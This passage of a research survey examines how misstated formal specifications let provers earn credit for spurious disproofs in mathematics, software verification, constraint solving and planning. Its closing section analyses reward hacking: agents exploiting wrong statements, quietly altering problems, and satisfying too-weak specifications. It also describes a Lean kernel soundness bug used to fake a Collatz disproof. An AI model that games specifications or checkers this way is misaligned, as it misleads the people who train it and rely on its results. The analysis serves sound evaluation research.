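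where each bracket counts as 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if not. In the division example, a = 0 and b = 0 earns 0.2. It violates b ≠ 0, but it is not a counterexample, because 0 / 0 · 0 is 0 in Lean and the equation holds. The reward then serves as a weight in fine-tuning, so the models learn more from attempts with a higher reward.

Models trained with this partial reward solved about 49% of 3,000 held-out validation tasks at the first attempt and 54% within nine attempts, compared with 43% and 47% for models trained on the main reward alone.

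Li and colleagues also built three benchmarks. For-Counter consists of CounterMath problems that a model translated into Lean. Veri-Reason tests whether a model can refute faulty steps in machine-written proofs. Veri-Formalize contains Lean translations of correct theorems that Li and colleagues describe as unprovable. The table gives the number of problems solved by the fine-tuned pair and by the best of nine other models:

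| Benchmark | Problems | Best other model, 1 attempt | Fine-tuned pair, 1 attempt | Best other model, 9 attempts | Fine-tuned pair, 9 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-Counter | 1,058 | 127 | 222 | 224 | 302 |
| Veri-Reason | about 3,000 | 144 | 213 | 234 | 295 |
| Veri-Formalize | about 3,000 | 111 | 174 | 249 | 313 |

With one attempt per problem, the pair solved 47% to 74% more problems than the best competitor. The other models were small provers and general models from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't show how the method compares with current systems.

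Most of the improvement came from writing better Lean proofs. The original two models solved 26.2% of the validation tasks with one attempt at each. Fine-tuning only the model that proposes counterexamples raised this to 30.9%, fine-tuning only the prover raised it to 47.2%, and fine-tuning both raised it to 49.8%.

Unreliable feedback on the proposals may be part of the reason. Lean checks only that *some* x has the required property, not that the prover used the x it was given, and the 7B prover often ignored the suggestion. A bad proposal can therefore earn the full reward if the prover finds a different counterexample.

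A more serious problem is that an earlier draft of the paper misstated the target. The paper's main example is about sequences of integers in which, under the given conditions, x(14) always equals x(13) + 103. The theorem states that if x(13) is not 420, then x(14) is not 523. Once the hypothesis is removed, a counterexample needs x(14) = 523, but the draft printed the target with x(14) ≠ 523, which is met when the theorem's conclusion *holds*. The draft labelled a model response with x(14) = 0 as correct.

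Li and colleagues have since corrected the example and marked the old outputs as errors. They do not report repeating the training, so it is unclear whether the mistake affected only the printed example or also the 575,000 tasks and the validation scores. This doubt applies less to the For-Counter problems, because they come from textbooks of counterexamples rather than from deleting hypotheses.

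Tasks made in this way have no informal goal behind the Lean statement, so a disproof cannot be spurious. But many misformalizations also look like true theorems with one hypothesis missing, so a model that practises on half a million such statements is learning to find the case that a careless translator forgot to exclude. Li and colleagues use this skill in Veri-Formalize, where each disproof exposes a bad translation of a correct theorem. The fine-tuned pair refuted only about a tenth of those statements in nine attempts, so a failed search for a disproof is weak evidence that a translation is right.

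### Counting a disproof as a solution

On FrontierMath Erdős, a disproof counts as much as a proof because either resolves the conjecture. The wording of each statement therefore matters more than it would in a training set of millions. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 Lean statements from *Formal Conjectures*. Where that collection had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented the problem. An automatic pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation for faithfulness.

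The prove-or-disprove format does not fit every problem. The answer to how many colours the plane needs is a number, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures: that the number is exactly 5, exactly 6 or exactly 7. Proving any one of them would disprove the other two. A model could also disprove "exactly 7" by showing how to colour the plane with six colours, which would count as one resolved conjecture even though the answer could still be 5 or 6.

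The agent works in a container without network access and can change anything inside it, including its copy of the statement. Only the text of its submission leaves the container. In a second container, Comparator then checks that text against the trusted copy of the statement.

GPT-6 Astra's two successes in the benchmark run were a disproof of Erdős Problem 74, which cost $218 and took 15 hours, and a proof of Problem 126, which cost $247. It also disproved Problem 1, but this did not count because it cost $405, over the $300 limit. Adamczewski and Bloom later made more attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures, three by proof and two by disproof. It disproved Problem 74 in all six attempts, once for only $47, and Problem 1 in two of four.

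These disproofs take much more work than showing that a statement fails at n = 0. Problem 74 concerns infinite graphs in which every subgraph with n vertices can be made two-colourable by removing at most f(n) edges. The conjecture was that for every function f that grows to infinity, however slowly, some graph of this kind needs infinitely many colours. To disprove it, Astra had to find one such f for which no graph of this kind needs infinitely many colours. It did so by proving that, for its choice of f, every graph meeting the condition can be coloured with at most three colours.

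Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, is about sets of n positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed positive constant times 2ⁿ. No single set can refute this, because the bound would still hold for that set with a smaller constant. Astra proved that for every positive constant, there is a set whose largest number is below that constant times 2ⁿ.

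Bloom has written informal accounts of all five arguments, which mathematicians have yet to work through in detail. Such accounts explain the mathematics and provide a second chance to notice if a disproof addresses the wrong question.

The h1 system of Moalla and colleagues also accepts disproofs for some of its tasks, but it doesn't train the model. When its external checker rejects a submission, another model summarises what happened, and the first model continues from there. The instructions include rules for disproofs and tell the model not to give up just because a problem is open.

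Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 statements from *Formal Conjectures* that were marked as open. They report that it settled eight, all by proof. It also produced short disproofs of several misformalized statements, which they list separately as formalization errors the system found. The checker had accepted these disproofs like any others, so identifying the errors required comparing the statements with the conjectures they were meant to express.

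### The systems compared

In the table, "whole statement" means the true negation, and "conclusion only" means that the hypotheses stay in place.

| System | Who writes the statement | What it negates | What a disproof earns | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover | A language model | Conclusion only | The search stops, and the disproof becomes training data | None reported for individual disproofs |
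| AlphaProof | Mostly a language model | Not given in the settings | The statement leaves circulation; the settings give no reward | Experts tested the translator on a sample of problems |
| Models trained by Li and colleagues | A program that deletes a hypothesis from a proved theorem | Whole statement, after the correction | 0.8, plus 0.2 for the easier target | None reported, and no informal goal to compare with |
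| FrontierMath Erdős | Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* (50) and an automatic pipeline (18) | Whole statement | The same as a proof | Bloom chose or reviewed the statements and wrote accounts of the solutions |
| h1, on open problems | Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* | The form that its checker accepts | The run ends | Moalla and colleagues listed misformalizations separately |

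## Disproofs of wrongly stated mathematical problems

Moalla and colleagues report disproofs from h1's run on open problems, but none of them settled a conjecture. Rewarding disproofs in that run would apparently have rewarded only formalization errors. By contrast, the two conjectures that GPT-6 Astra disproved on FrontierMath Erdős were themselves false.

### What h1 found

The clearest case is the smooth Poincaré conjecture in dimension four. A manifold is a space that looks flat close up, as the surface of the Earth does. The conjecture is that a smooth four-dimensional manifold must be a standard sphere if it has the same overall shape as one, in a loose sense called homotopy equivalence. Topologists take for granted that manifolds are *Hausdorff*, meaning that any two points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. In Lean this is a separate hypothesis, `T2Space`, which the Lean version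 of the conjecture left out.

Without that hypothesis, some odd spaces count as manifolds. One example is made by gluing half of a patch onto a sphere of the same dimension. Each point on the edge of the glued half then has two copies, one on the sphere and one on the patch, and every neighbourhood of one copy overlaps every neighbourhood of the other. The loose half of the patch can slide back into the glued half, so the space is homotopy equivalent to the sphere, but it is not homeomorphic to it because it is not Hausdorff.

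Because the hypothesis was missing, the statement also covered manifolds of this kind, and h1 found a short disproof. Around the same time, a contributor to *Formal Conjectures* added the hypothesis and a Lean counterexample to the old version. The conjecture itself is still open, so nobody knows yet whether the disproof was spurious in the strict sense or gave the right verdict by luck. In either case, the disproof is not evidence about four-dimensional spheres.

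Moalla and colleagues list other faulty statements too:

| Problem | Intended | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős 507 | The smallest area of a triangle whose corners are three distinct points of a set | Areas could be negative, and corners could coincide |
| Green 16 | A quantity that depends on N | One number for every N |
| Erdős 566 and 567 | The ordinary Ramsey number, which counts the vertices of a complete graph | The size Ramsey number, which counts the edges of any suitable graph |
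| Lam–Litt | An identity involving fractions | A denominator could be 0 at the starting point, which made the identity degenerate |
| Written on the Wall II, 100 | A bound that uses the degrees in the complement of a graph | The same bound with the degrees in the graph itself |
| Written on the Wall II, 314 | A condition on the largest induced path | A condition on a different measure of induced paths |

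They name only the Poincaré conjecture as a case where a disproof exposed the error, so the other errors may have been found in other ways.

Written on the Wall II is a list of conjectures about graphs. Its Conjecture 100 is useful because h1 went on to prove the corrected version, so any disproof of the faulty one is certainly spurious. The conjecture puts a limit on α, the largest number of vertices in a connected graph with no edges between them:

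α ≤ ⌈(L + D/2) / 2⌉

The brackets denote rounding up. L is the largest value obtained by computing α for each vertex's neighbours. D is the square root of the sum of the squared degrees in the complement, the graph that has an edge wherever the original has none. The Lean version computed D from the degrees in the original graph instead.

A star with five points refutes that version. Its centre is joined to five outer vertices, which have no edges between them, so α and L are both 5. In the complement, each outer vertex has degree 4 and the centre has degree 0, so D = √80 ≈ 8.9 and the bound is 5, as it should be. In the star itself, the centre has degree 5 and each outer vertex has degree 1, so D = √30 ≈ 5.5 and the bound is 4, which is too small.

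Some statements had a different weakness in that they let the solver fill in the answer. Open Quantum Problem 13 is to find the maximum number of "mutually unbiased bases", a special family of measurements, in a six-dimensional quantum system. The solver can enter an absurdly large number and disprove the resulting statement. It can also define the answer as "whatever the maximum is" and prove that the maximum equals itself. Moalla and colleagues count neither as a solution, and rewrote the statement with the conjectured answer, 3, already filled in.

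### A trivial answer to Erdős 918

The draft of Erdős Problem 918 described earlier asked for a graph on ℵ₂ vertices in which every induced subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices needs exactly ℵ₀ colours, instead of at most ℵ₀. AlphaProof found a trivial solution.

No such graph exists. Under the draft's condition, any ℵ₁ of its vertices can be coloured with ℵ₀ colours. Some colour must then cover ℵ₁ vertices, because a union of ℵ₀ countable sets is countable. The vertices of that colour have no edges between them, so one colour is enough for them. This contradicts the draft's condition that any ℵ₁ vertices need ℵ₀ colours.

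With "at most" restored, a subgraph that needs one colour is allowed, so the argument fails. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the intended wording became clear only after AlphaProof and commenters on the Erdős problems website had found trivial solutions. The faulty version was an internal draft, so the mistake did little harm.

### Two meanings of "density"

Google DeepMind later built AlphaProof Nexus, in which a language model edits a Lean proof and can call AlphaProof to settle smaller steps. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran it on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then in *Formal Conjectures*, and it solved nine. After each success, experts on the team checked that the statement matched the original problem. In two cases, the results exposed an ambiguity in the word "density".

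The density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set. This limit may not exist. For example, the share of numbers with an even number of digits is about 91% at N = 99, 9% at N = 999 and 91% again at N = 9,999, and it keeps swinging between these values. The set of such numbers has an *upper density* of 10/11 and a *lower density* of 1/11, but no density.

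Part (i) of Erdős Problem 741 starts with a set A for which A + A, the set of all sums of two members of A, has positive density. The question is whether one can always split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density. The Lean version required actual densities, and the agent disproved it. The website then changed "density" to "upper density", and the agent proved the new version. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741* still lists the disproof, with a note that it uses a literal interpretation of "positive density".

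Together, the two results show what went wrong with the literal version. Let A be a counterexample to it. A + A has positive density, and therefore positive upper density, so by the later theorem A can be split into two parts whose sumsets both have positive upper density. This split must still fail the literal version, so at least one of the two sumsets has no density, meaning that the proportion of numbers up to N that it contains does not converge as N grows.

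It is debatable whether this disproof was spurious. The Lean version followed the question's wording, and Erdős may not have considered sets without a density. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the website now marks Problem 741 as solved, but they describe the lower-density reading as still open.

The same ambiguity mattered less in Problem 125. There, A is the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, B is the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, and the question is whether A + B has positive density. The agent first settled the literal version. After the website changed the wording to "lower density", the agent proved that the lower density is zero. This also rules out positive density in the literal sense, because if a set has a density, its lower density equals it.

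Tsoukalas and colleagues describe a third mismatch, in the 57th problem on Ben Green's list, which asks whether two classes of functions on a group are the same. The agent solved the problem for real-valued functions, but the team learned only from private correspondence with Green that the question was about complex-valued ones. The agent couldn't settle that version immediately. After numerical experiments suggested a counterexample on the group with three elements, the team stated it in Lean and the agent proved that it works, which disproved the version Green intended.

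### A lemma that was too easy

A proof can also expose a misstated goal. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes a case from a project to formalize the Prime Number Theorem and related results. AlphaProof very quickly proved the Lean version of an inequality the project needed. Somebody then pointed out that the statement used division of natural numbers instead of real division, so Lean evaluated 3/2 as 1 and n^(3/2) as n.

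GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, had written the Lean version from the informal text. Tao had not reviewed it carefully enough, because it passed Lean's type check and "looked" right. Tao approved a repair that corrected the statement and removed the proof, and opened a new task for the intended inequality. In this case, the mistaken statement was still provable. If n^(3/2) is the upper bound in an inequality, replacing it with n makes the claim stronger and possibly false, and a prover might then quickly disprove it.

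Tao thinks the project would have found the error eventually, when somebody tried to use the lemma in a later proof and it did not fit. This depends on the final theorems being stated correctly. A disproof usually gets no such test, because people stop working on a conjecture once it counts as false, and nobody needs to use the disproof in anything else.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, a formal disproof of the Jacobian conjecture did refute the intended statement. The conjecture is that a map whose coordinates are polynomials has an inverse whose coordinates are also polynomials if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere. This determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point.

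On 19 July, Levent Alpöge published a three-dimensional counterexample to the conjecture and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with finding it. *Formal Conjectures* already contained a Lean statement of the conjecture, and a formal disproof of that statement confirmed the result. Because the statement was written before the counterexample was found, nobody could have adjusted it to fit.

That protection is limited, because the faulty Poincaré statement was also older than h1's disproof. The stronger reason to trust the Jacobian result is that mathematicians can understand and check the counterexample without Lean, which makes the Lean proof a second check. The counterexample is an explicit map, so they can calculate its determinant and confirm that, for example, two different points map to the same point. Terence Tao published an explanation of it two days after the announcement.

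### The Collatz "disproof"

Another famous conjecture, the Collatz conjecture, appeared to be disproved in the same week. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that was made with the help of AI and contained no `sorry`.

The problem was stated correctly, but the proof was invalid. According to the Lean developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the file exploited a kernel bug affecting nested inductive types, which are data types whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers released a fix for review within an hour.

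Kumar's bug was different from the one Patrick Hulin had found. The developers warn in their release note for Lean (2026) that a malicious program could exploit Kumar's bug even when Comparator did the checking. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and a separate, recently fixed bug in nanoda. The developers therefore advised anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

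Testing can distinguish a kernel bug from a misformalization, though both can make a machine appear to refute something people believed. The trick behind the Collatz file would also "prove" the Collatz conjecture, whereas a misstated conjecture never has both a proof and a disproof. Once the kernel is fixed, it will reject the Collatz file, but every correct checker will still accept the disproof of the old Poincaré statement.

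### Signs of a spurious disproof

A short argument is the most obvious warning sign that a problem is misstated. h1's disproof of the Poincaré statement was short, the solution to the draft of Problem 918 was trivial, and AlphaProof proved Tao's lemma quickly. But these are only three cases. Even if 60% of results on misstated problems took long arguments, three picked at random would all have short ones about 6% of the time. These three were also not picked at random, since people are more likely to recheck an answer that comes easily.

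Genuine results can also be quick. The second part of Problem 741 had been open since 1994, and AlphaProof Nexus's agents solved it for less than $25 on average. One of GPT-6 Astra's disproofs of Problem 74 cost $47. A short disproof is a good reason to reread the statement, but not to reject the result automatically.

Whether a disproof uses an extreme or degenerate case is a little more informative. The Poincaré disproof depended on spaces that topologists exclude by definition, and the literal version of Problem 741 failed because of sets without a density. But the star that refutes the faulty Conjecture 100 is an ordinary graph, and the counterexample to Green's problem is genuine even though it uses a three-element group. Whether a case is small or strange matters less than whether a specialist who knows the field's conventions would accept it as an instance of the problem.

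Experts may also notice that a result is surprising. Tao warns that AI tools may not "notice" when a lemma is suspiciously easy, whereas a person formalizing it would. People who inspect the results of prover runs on *Formal Conjectures* mostly find misformalizations, so it is sensible to start by suspecting a surprising result on an open problem, although the Jacobian counterexample was both surprising and real. Obscure conjectures on integer sequences, of which AlphaProof Nexus attempted 492, are harder to check this way because few people have a firm expectation that a result could contradict.

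The most reliable test of these results is whether they still hold after someone corrects the statement. The answer to Problem 125 still held, and so did Aristotle's proof of Erdős Problem 124, because it never used the unintended extra hypothesis in the Lean version. In the other cases, the answer to part (i) of Problem 741 reversed, the argument about Problem 918 no longer worked, and Tao's project had to start again on its inequality.

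If a formal statement is weaker than the intended claim, disproving it also disproves the claim, because the claim implies it. AlphaProof Nexus settled Erdős Problem 26 this way, by disproving a weaker variant that Gérald Tenenbaum had proposed.

Otherwise, testing for survival amounts to solving the corrected problem, so this sign is reliable almost by definition. It also takes the most work to check, and it can be used only after someone has found the mistake. A long disproof of a subtly wrong statement about an obscure sequence could go unnoticed, and if this has already happened, these examples would not include it.

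## Wrong specifications in software, constraint solving and planning

A false claim that a timetable or program cannot exist is often easier to catch than a spurious disproof about an obscure sequence, because somebody may produce the timetable or program. Both errors come from a correct proof about a wrong specification.

### Three meetings in two rooms

Suppose an office has to hold three meetings and has two rooms and two time slots. That makes four places, so the meetings fit with one to spare. The office could look for a timetable with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of requirements. Somebody first has to write the requirements in a modelling language such as MiniZinc, which, as *CP-SynC* (2026) explains, several kinds of solver can then work on. Here is a faulty model:

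```
include "globals.mzn";
array[1..3] of var 1..2: room;
array[1..3] of var 1..2: slot;
constraint all_different(room);
solve satisfy;
```

The two `array` lines give each meeting a room and a slot, numbered 1 or 2. The constraint `all_different` forces the values in a list to be distinct, which *Gala* (2025) calls a common requirement in scheduling. The writer wanted to stop meetings from colliding, but this line demands a different room for every meeting, so each room can host only one. That leaves two places for three meetings. The correct constraint lets two meetings share a room if their slots differ (`\/` means "or"):

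```
constraint forall(i, j in 1..3 where i < j)
  (room[i] != room[j] \/ slot[i] != slot[j]);
```

Many solvers translate such a model into *clauses*. A clause is a list of true-or-false statements, at least one of which must be true. Let A1 mean "meeting 1 is in room A", and so on. The faulty model becomes nine clauses. Three of them, such as "A1 or B1", give each meeting a room. The other six, such as "not A1 or not A2", keep any two meetings out of the same room.

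When a solver finds that no combination works, it can write a proof in a format called DRAT. The proof adds clauses one at a time, and a checker confirms that no addition turns a solvable problem into an unsolvable one. If the proof reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, the original clauses had no solution. Two additions are enough here:

1. "Not A1". If meeting 1 were in room A, meetings 2 and 3 would both have to be in room B, which a clause forbids.
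2. The empty clause. Meeting 1 must now be in room B, so meetings 2 and 3 must both be in room A, which another clause forbids.

The checker correctly accepts this infeasibility certificate, but it checks only the nine clauses, and none of them includes a time slot. The office can still put meetings 1 and 2 in separate rooms at nine o'clock and meeting 3 in either room at ten.

Researchers are trying to certify some of the steps between the model and the clauses. For example, *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026) covers grounders, which expand general rules into all their concrete cases. Certification guards against bugs in the translation software, but the error in the meeting model came earlier, when somebody turned the office's request into MiniZinc. *Text2Zinc* (2025) warns of misreadings at this step, because the people who know the problem often can't write the model themselves.

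### How well language models write constraint models

Most available measurements are for optimization models, which have constraints and a quantity to minimise or maximise. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (June 2026) lists best reported accuracies of 97.3% on the simple problems of NL4Opt, 57% on the industrial problems of IndustryOR, and 31.1% on RetailOpt-190, where several constraints interact. Newer models may well do better.

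Optimization-modeling benchmarks contain many errors. For *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025), 11 experts checked the problems and found error rates above 15% in every benchmark but one, and 54% in IndustryOR. *OptiMind* (2025) reports that 50% of IndustryOR, 51% of Mamo-Complex and 41% of OptMATH needed correction or clarification. Some of the faulty problems were infeasible as written, so an agent could have earned credit for proving them impossible without misreading them.

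*Large Language Models as Optimizers* treats the published accuracies as optimistic upper bounds because of these errors. In *OptiMind*, however, the same small model's accuracy rose from 40–60% to 70–90% after the team cleaned the three test sets. Wrong reference answers had apparently made the model look worse than it was.

### Programs that nobody could write

A program specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes the correct outputs. A proof that no program meets the specification is an infeasibility certificate, and a proof checker such as Lean's kernel can verify it. The person who writes the two conditions translates the intended task into formal terms.

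Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, built a benchmark from 43 real code repositories, with 2,705 specifications in Lean. While preparing it, they let agents submit proofs that a specification, or a group of specifications, was impossible to meet. One of these proofs concerned Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. A Base64 decoder has to recognise 64 ordinary characters and the sign "=", which pads the end of the text. One specification required the decoder to return `some none` for "=", marking it as padding. Another required it to return `none`, meaning "invalid", for every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character table. But "=" is one of those characters. Its code is 61, while "9" is 57 and "A" is 65. In simplified form, the contradiction looks like this:

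```lean
theorem no_decoder : ¬ ∃ f : UInt8 → Option (Option UInt8),
    f 61 = some none ∧
    ∀ c : UInt8, 57 < c ∧ c < 65 → f c = none :=
  fun ⟨f, pad, reject⟩ => by simp [reject 61 (by decide)] at pad
```

The theorem is that no function f meets both requirements, and the proof applies the second requirement to character 61, which is "=". Each requirement is easy to meet alone. Programmers have written Base64 decoders for decades, so the impossibility comes from the specification. GPT-5.5 found the conflict, which human reviewers had missed, and Ye and colleagues removed it by excluding "=" from the invalid range.

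In another repository, three specifications had to hold for every possible way of comparing two keys. GPT-5.5 refuted them with a comparison that gives the same answer for every pair. As in the mathematical examples, the specifications were too strong because they lacked an assumption, in this case about the comparison.

Ye and colleagues confirmed 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 repositories, along with 6 self-contradictory groups of specifications. Some of the proofs showed only that the reference program failed a specification, not that every program would. The 38 are about 1.4% of the final number of specifications, but people had already reviewed the specifications by hand. The method also cannot find a specification that is wrong but achievable.

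### Audits of verified-code benchmarks

The rate was far higher in CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems with specifications in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had language models compare each specification with its English description. They judged 80 specifications (50%) to be arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

By their summaries, at least 13 of the 80 require something impossible for some input. Two require a list of length n for every integer n, including negative ones. Others use "and" where they need "if". For instance, the specification for a problem about remainders modulo p requires that p is positive *and* the answer is right, when it should require the right answer *if* p is positive. Because p is an input, no program can satisfy this specification when p is 0.

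One of CLEVER's problems asks for a root of a polynomial of odd degree, and the Lean version requires the answer to be a rational number. The polynomial x³ + 2 has a real root but no rational one, so no program can return an exact root. The reference specification avoids this by accepting an approximation, which the English description never mentions. Every specification the models wrote required an exact root. An agent could prove such a specification impossible to satisfy, although a programmer can easily compute the root to as many decimal places as needed.

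Checks that took less work found far fewer defects. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications on random inputs and outputs and identified 18 defective entries in CLEVER. In the similar benchmark VERINA, it found 16 among 189, partly by using an automated prover. Most of the defects in both sets made the specification too weak. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives its 161 Lean entries from CLEVER a quality score of 97.6 out of 100, but the faults it lists beside the score, such as placeholders, unfinished definitions and near-duplicates, have little to do with what the specifications mean.

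A specification that is too weak lets an agent succeed without doing the task. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The paper's test set contains 182 pairs in the language Dafny where the specification does not match the requirement but the code still passes verification. Sosso and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and verified programs for 34 of the 81 CLEVER entries with a faulty specification or helper function.

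Language models also make many errors when they write specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had six models write specifications for 581 problems from the programming site Codeforces. They ran each one on real test cases, including some that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77.8% of its specifications passing every test. Two other leading models scored 57.8% and 51.1%, and three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%.

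They also looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and each input had exactly one right output. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them (82%). If it had "proved" one of those 153 problems impossible from its own specification, its own program could have refuted the claim.

### Plans and missing actions

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Its input is often in a language called PDDL, which uses two files. The domain file defines the available actions, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. Suppose a robot has to enter a locked office and is carrying the key, but the domain file contains only this action:

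```
(:action enter
  :parameters (?r)
  :precondition (unlocked ?r)
  :effect (inside ?r))
```

The robot can enter a room `?r` if the room is unlocked. Whoever wrote the file forgot to include an action for unlocking a door, so the planner finds no plan.

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) credits Eriksson, Röger and Helmert with two forms of certificate for unsolvable planning tasks. One is a set of situations that includes the start, has no action leading out of it, and never satisfies the goal. The situations where the office is locked and the robot is outside form such a set. A checker can confirm all three properties, but only for the actions in the file. If the file leaves out unlocking the door, the certificate passes even though the real robot could use its key.

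A missing fact can have the same effect. If the office had been unlocked from the start but the problem file didn't list `(unlocked office)`, PDDL would treat the office as locked. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that incomplete initial facts can make a task unsolvable and that planners reliably expose such failures. That holds if people already know a plan should exist. Otherwise, "no plan found" could mean either a faulty file or an impossible task.

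*PDDLCoder* (2026), a system that uses a language model to write PDDL, treats an unsolvable PDDL model as needing repair. This makes sense when users expect their tasks to be possible. If disproofs earned credit, the agent could be rewarded for an unsolvable model and would have less reason to look for the missing action.

Some certificates depend on a further translation. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) consider planning problems whose actions take time and can overlap. They translate each problem into a network of timed automata, which are abstract machines with clocks. A certificate for the network applies to the planning problem only if the translation is correct, so they verify the translation in the proof assistant Isabelle. As with the grounders, verifying the translation does not help if the original file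 lacks an action.

Evaluations of language models that write PDDL usually don't test whether they can recognise an impossible task. *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (2025) uses 300 problems from three simulated environments and counts a success only when the planner finds a correct plan. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) argues that earlier tests overestimated these models because the problems were small and their descriptions matched the PDDL almost line by line. A short request that expands into a large planning problem is harder to express correctly in PDDL.

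### Testing the claim against reality

| Domain | Certificate | What the checker confirms | Where errors of meaning enter | What would refute a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint solving | A proof log, for example in DRAT | The clauses have no solution | The model of the requirements | A timetable that works |
| Software | A proof that no program meets the specification | The written conditions cannot all hold | The preconditions and postconditions | A program that works |
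| Planning | A set of situations that no action can leave | The listed actions never reach the goal | The actions, initial facts and goal | A plan that works when carried out |
| Mathematics | A proof of the negation | The formal statement is false | The statement and its definitions | Sometimes an example, often only another proof |

The timetable is the easiest to test because anyone in the office can see within seconds, without reading the model or the certificate, that three meetings in three separate places do not conflict.

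A working program is nearly as good, but somebody has to decide whether it works. Tests cover only some inputs, and people may disagree about unusual ones. For the specifications that demand a list of negative length, a programmer would say that nobody wanted an answer for negative n.

Testing a plan can be slower and riskier, since a robot may need hours to carry it out or may break something on the way. A simulator is faster and safer, but one built from the same faulty file would reject the correct plan because it has no action for unlocking doors. A less direct test is to look for "excuses", which are changes to the initial facts or the model that would make an unsolvable task solvable. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) describes earlier work on them. For the robot, an excuse might be "if the office were unlocked", and its owner would immediately think of the key.

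In mathematics, the difficulty of refuting a wrong result varies more. If a disproof rests on a specific number, people can try that number in the original claim. For example, n = 0 is not a counterexample to n − 1 + 1 = n in ordinary arithmetic. If a certificate rules out a certain kind of graph, finding one such graph would refute it. But only a proof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture could refute a claim that the conjecture is false.

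Even the easy tests work only when a solution is already known. A trainer who has a working timetable can reject a false certificate of impossibility, but doesn't need an agent to say whether the task is possible. Disproof credit is most useful for tasks that nobody has solved, and for those tasks a certificate based on a wrong model may go unchallenged until someone happens to find a solution.

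## How rewarding disproofs can teach an agent to exploit wrong statements

A trainer who rewards a spurious disproof draws a wrong conclusion, as anyone relying on it would, and also changes how the agent behaves on later tasks.

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring, without doing what the score was meant to measure. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to models that quietly alter the problem they have to prove. An agent can reward hack without intending to. If it refutes a wrongly stated theorem, it may have followed its instructions exactly, and the kernel is right to accept the proof. This still counts as reward hacking because the trainer wanted the agent to work on the informal goal.

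### From a wrong statement to a habit

The argument that disproof credit leads to reward hacking has six steps:

1. Some formal statements are wrong. The audits described earlier observed this directly.
2. Some of the wrong statements are false, so their negations have proofs. This is also an observation: 104 of the 367 ProofNet statements in one audit were false.
3. The refutations are often short. Moalla and colleagues describe h1's disproofs of misstated conjectures as short, while its accepted attempts elsewhere ran to as many as 7,124 lines of Lean or 95 hours of work. This is an observation too, but it rests on a handful of cases.
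4. Disproof credit pays for these refutations in full. This follows from the payment rule, because the checker reads only the formal statement.
5. Training strengthens whatever produced a rewarded proof. *Aristotle* describes a common method called expert iteration, in which a system searches for proofs and then trains its model on the ones it found. Xin and colleagues trained on disproofs as well, including disproofs of mistranslated statements.
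6. The agent gets better at finding flaws in statements and spends more of its effort looking for them. Experiments support the claim that it gets better. The shift in effort is an inference.

Without disproof credit, step 4 fails. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a prover that earned 1 for proving the formal statement and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, a false statement wastes computing time but earns no reward, so the agent learns no bad habit from it. The agent can still earn reward from statements that are too weak, since proving them takes less work than the goal requires. Disproof credit lets it also earn reward from statements that are too strong.

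### How many disproofs would be spurious

Suppose a trainer sets N tasks. In a share m of them, the goal is achievable but the formal statement is false. In a share q, the goal is truly impossible and the statement is faithful. The agent disproves a task of the misstated kind with probability a and a truly impossible one with probability b. On average it produces maN spurious disproofs and qbN genuine ones, so the share of disproofs that are spurious is

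ma / (ma + qb).

The formula leaves out impossible goals with faulty statements, where a disproof gives the right verdict by luck.

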